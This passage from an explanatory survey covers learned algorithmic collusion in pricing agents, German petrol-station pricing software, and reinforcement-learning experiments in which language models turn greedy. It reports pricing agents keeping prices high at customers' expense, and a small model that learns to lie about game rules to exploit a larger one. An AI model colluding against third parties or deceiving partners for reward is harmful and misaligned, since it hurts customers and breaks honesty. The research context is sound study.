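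When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own, and both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both agents had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the agent that made it, typically by 3–4%.

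After a small forced price cut, both agents set even lower prices before returning to higher ones. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is consistent with punishment but would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to a stable level. They conclude that the agents had learned to collude without being instructed to and without communicating.

However, the learned behaviour depended heavily on the partner. When agents from different training runs were paired, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the new pairs kept learning, they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

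### Learned reciprocity or an artefact of learning?

Economists call algorithmic collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if prices stay high only because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) classifies one of its own results, in which Q-learning firms lock in high prices, as spurious.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe one way agents can cooperate without punishment. Suppose two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section tend to change their actions at about the same time. Each then finds that cooperating usually earns 3 and defecting usually earns 1, so both prefer to cooperate, although either could get 4 by defecting alone. Random exploration can correct this mistake, but in one version of their game the agents would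 have to explore about 70% of the time to be sure of learning to defect, and researchers typically use 10% or less. Banchio and Mantegazza still call this collusion, because the outcome looks the same as when firms that cannot monitor prices perfectly sustain collusion by punishing each other.

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso challenged the punishment explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, stopped all learning and examined the finished policies. They first confirmed the original result by showing that a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

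They then forced one agent to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other agent again responded with a lower price. This response has no obvious use in deterring undercutting, and amTFT would record no debit, because the agent that raised its price has not gained from it. Grim trigger, however, punishes any departure from the expected move, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule need not distinguish price cuts from price rises.

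They put more weight on a second finding. In 914 pairs, the policies led back to the same long-run prices from all 225 possible states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The recovery is therefore uninformative, but this finding isn't evidence against punishment. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every state of the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a player that defects once against such a partner gains 1 point and then loses 2.

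The strongest evidence against deterrence is that agents could have gained substantially from a better policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's most profitable policy against its rival's fixed policy, accounting for all of the rival's reactions. Switching to it raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in every pair but one, at least one agent could gain by switching. At the average learned price, undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise profits by only about 10%. The best policies therefore probably also steer the rival towards higher prices, much as M-FOS steers a naive learner.

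This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their sessions ended in equilibrium, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one-step changes in the states that the agents normally visit. Such a test can miss a plan that leads to other states and keeps deviating. Differences in training also explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

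Two further tests indicate that the agents had not learned a general strategy of conditional cooperation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired the agents with a grim trigger player that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods and so lost its cooperation permanently. When they paired agents from different runs, without letting them learn further, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The agents could store a punishment rule, since the researchers built two such rules by hand in the same table of states and prices.

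The agents' prices also depended on how many options they had. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that when agents chose from 100 prices instead of 15, prices rose only 24% of the way to the monopoly level, equivalent to a profit gain of about 37%. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The newer experiment stopped after two million steps regardless of the table's size, so its agents may not have finished learning.

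The agents seem to have learned a weak form of reciprocity. They respond to a price cut in a way that makes a single cut unprofitable, and the low profits of agents without memory suggest that such responses matter. But a partner that plans ahead can exploit them, and they cooperate reliably only with the partner they trained with. This kind of training would not give a principal a strategy that works with unfamiliar agents, which is what amTFT is meant to provide.

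### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report price changes to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in their behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article of the same name. It uses four measures: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it reacts to competitors, and how strongly it responds to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each station, they found the week with the sharpest change in each measure. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four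 weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. A new manager, for example, might buy the software and also run the station better. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This works if a brand's head office encourages adoption but does not change its stations' margins in some other way.

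Adoption raised margins by an estimated 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. If margins had risen only because the software predicted demand better, a lone adopter or a local monopolist should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened.

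In a 2021 working paper on the same market, Assad and colleagues looked for signs of learned collusion in places with two stations. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. The stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but their response to price increases did not change. This version used three measures instead of four to identify adopters, classed about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average margin increase of 9%. The average effect therefore depends on how the researchers identify adopters, but the estimate for markets where both stations adopted was 38%, close to the later figure.

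These data cannot show which strategy the software used, because they contain prices and not the programs that set them. A station that matches a price cut may be punishing its rival or trying to keep its customers. The year's delay is consistent with learning, but the simulated agents learned much more slowly. At five minutes per period, a typical run of 850,000 periods would last about eight years, so software that learned to collude within a year would have to learn faster than the simulated agents or have trained on older data.

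The researchers also don't know whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If one supplier uses data from several competitors to set all their prices, it can coordinate those prices centrally, which would be closer to team reward than to reciprocity. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the software firms or petrol brands in their study behaved anticompetitively.

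### When cooperation harms customers

In the games in earlier sections, cooperation usually benefited everyone whose payoff the researchers counted. But when firms in a market cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as agents keeping their payoffs above the one-shot equilibrium at the expense of a third party.

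The size of the harm follows from the demand formula in Calvano and colleagues' model. The table adds the customers' surplus, the value they place on their purchases beyond what they pay. As before, all amounts except the price are multiplied by 100.

| Outcome | Price | Firms' joint profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Average learned price | 1.78 | 64.4 | 44.5 | 108.9 |
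| Monopoly | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At the average learned price, the firms together gain about 20 points and their customers lose 27. Part of the customers' loss goes to the firms, and the rest arises because some customers stop buying.

Team reward would be worse for the customers. If the two firms trained their agents on joint profit and the training worked, the agents would charge the monopoly price. Compared with the average learned price, the firms would gain another 3 points and the customers would lose another 12. Social welfare, which leaves the customers out, is highest under monopoly, but including them reverses the order.

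Many features of a good conditional cooperator, such as prompt punishment and a quick return to cooperation, are therefore bad for customers when a pricing agent has them. A designer would normally try to prevent mistakes that destroy cooperation, but among pricing agents these mistakes lower prices.

Competition law treats the two approaches differently. According to Clark and Ershov, existing law covers firms that explicitly agree to collude through software, which would presumably include rivals that agree to train their agents on joint profit. But in most countries a firm does not break the law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if its agent and a rival's agent then learn to keep prices high.

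Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspected algorithms and test them in a simulated market, which they cannot do with human managers. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes to detect and remove punishments between agents, which would help only if those punishments sustain high prices. If prices are high because the agents never discovered a better plan, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe, separating the agents should work better, at least until the new pairs learn to coordinate.

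### Language models trained on their own reward

The pricing agents started with no knowledge of their market. Language models have already learned much about human behaviour, including norms of fairness, so they might cooperate where simpler learners do not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any tendency to cooperate persists after reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward.

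The experiments used open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and three two-player games. The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall advice about the game. In the second, Split No-Comm, players who couldn't talk to each other divided hats, books and balls, which they valued differently.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, but neither knows who has won until they talk. Each sends a message and then claims some of the coins. If they claim more coins than there are, they share them in proportion to their claims. The pair does best if both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes everything. The reported payoffs fit a game with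 ten coins, in which honest players average 50 points a round. If the player with the losing hand also claims all ten, each player gets five, so the one with the losing hand gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they were partly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating during training. In Split No-Comm they learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

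Language models trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly in Trust-and-Split, scoring 49.9 points each. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with models trained on their own individual reward, they scored 17.5 points and their opponents 50.6. Language models trained on team reward are therefore as easy to exploit as the small networks in Coins.

### Training language models to reciprocate

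Piche and colleagues sought reciprocity by adapting Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method like those in the section on partners that keep learning. LOLA would be impractical here because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so the training signal is approximately

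own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × partner's advantage.

The designer chooses β, and older advantages count for less than recent ones. Suppose β is 0.5 and an action loses the agent 1 point but gains its partner 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the signal is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training reinforces the action. If they add up to −2, the signal is −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when things have been going well for the agent and to withhold help when they have been going badly. A Reciprocator's reward works in much the same way, except that it depends on a running balance between the two players.

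The agents also trained against earlier versions of themselves. They needed the partner's advantages only during training. The table converts the payoffs that Piche and colleagues report for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct into the three tournament scores. The fixed cooperator's SelfMatch and IncentC are estimates based on the highest possible joint payoff.

| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
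|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Always cooperates | about 128 | −14.2 | about −14 |
| Split No-Comm | Always defects | 82.5 | 0 | −14.2 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | Summed reward | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | Own reward | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

In both games, Advantage Alignment is the only method that gives a partner a reason to cooperate, and it loses little to a defector. Its joint payoff is about 14% below the maximum possible in Split No-Comm and 17% below in Trust-and-Split. Much of this shortfall comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46.

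Advantage Alignment agents also exploited unconditional cooperators. They scored 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm, and 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents exploited cooperators much more, but an owner who deployed a team-reward agent against Advantage Alignment agents would still get less than an equal share.

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new learners against them on the learners' own reward. The new learners learned to cooperate, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins learners did with an amTFT teacher. However, whenever two trained agents met in the experiments, both came from training runs with the same random seed. The SelfMatch scores therefore don't show whether Advantage Alignment agents from different runs would cooperate, and the pricing agents failed badly on that kind of test.

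### Prompted language models

A principal can also instruct a language model to reciprocate without training it further. Piche and colleagues prompted such a model to play strategies like tit-for-tat. It did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games, where it had to decide what counted as a fair claim.

Larger models could also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agent on its own reward against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, said that it therefore valued the coins more, and asked its partner to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although the claim was false under the game's rules. Training against GPT-5 nano, also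 at low reasoning effort, gave a similar result, though in a single run.

The attacker in these experiments could practise against its victim any number of times, as a rival could with any publicly available model. The experiments did not test GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5 nano at higher reasoning effort, where the models might have noticed the false claim.

Piche and colleagues cite other work with mixed results. Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that language models can cooperate in some settings, while Akata and colleagues (2025) found them fragile in games that require coordination. Segura and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to steer opponents into outcomes that left them open to exploitation, so the extortion problem extends beyond small networks.

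All of Piche and colleagues' results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and most from models with only a few billion parameters. The successful Advantage Alignment runs all used the Qwen-2.5 family. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The results are good evidence that training on individual reward can remove a language model's cooperative habits, but they do not show how easily a newer, more capable model could be exploited or taught to reciprocate.
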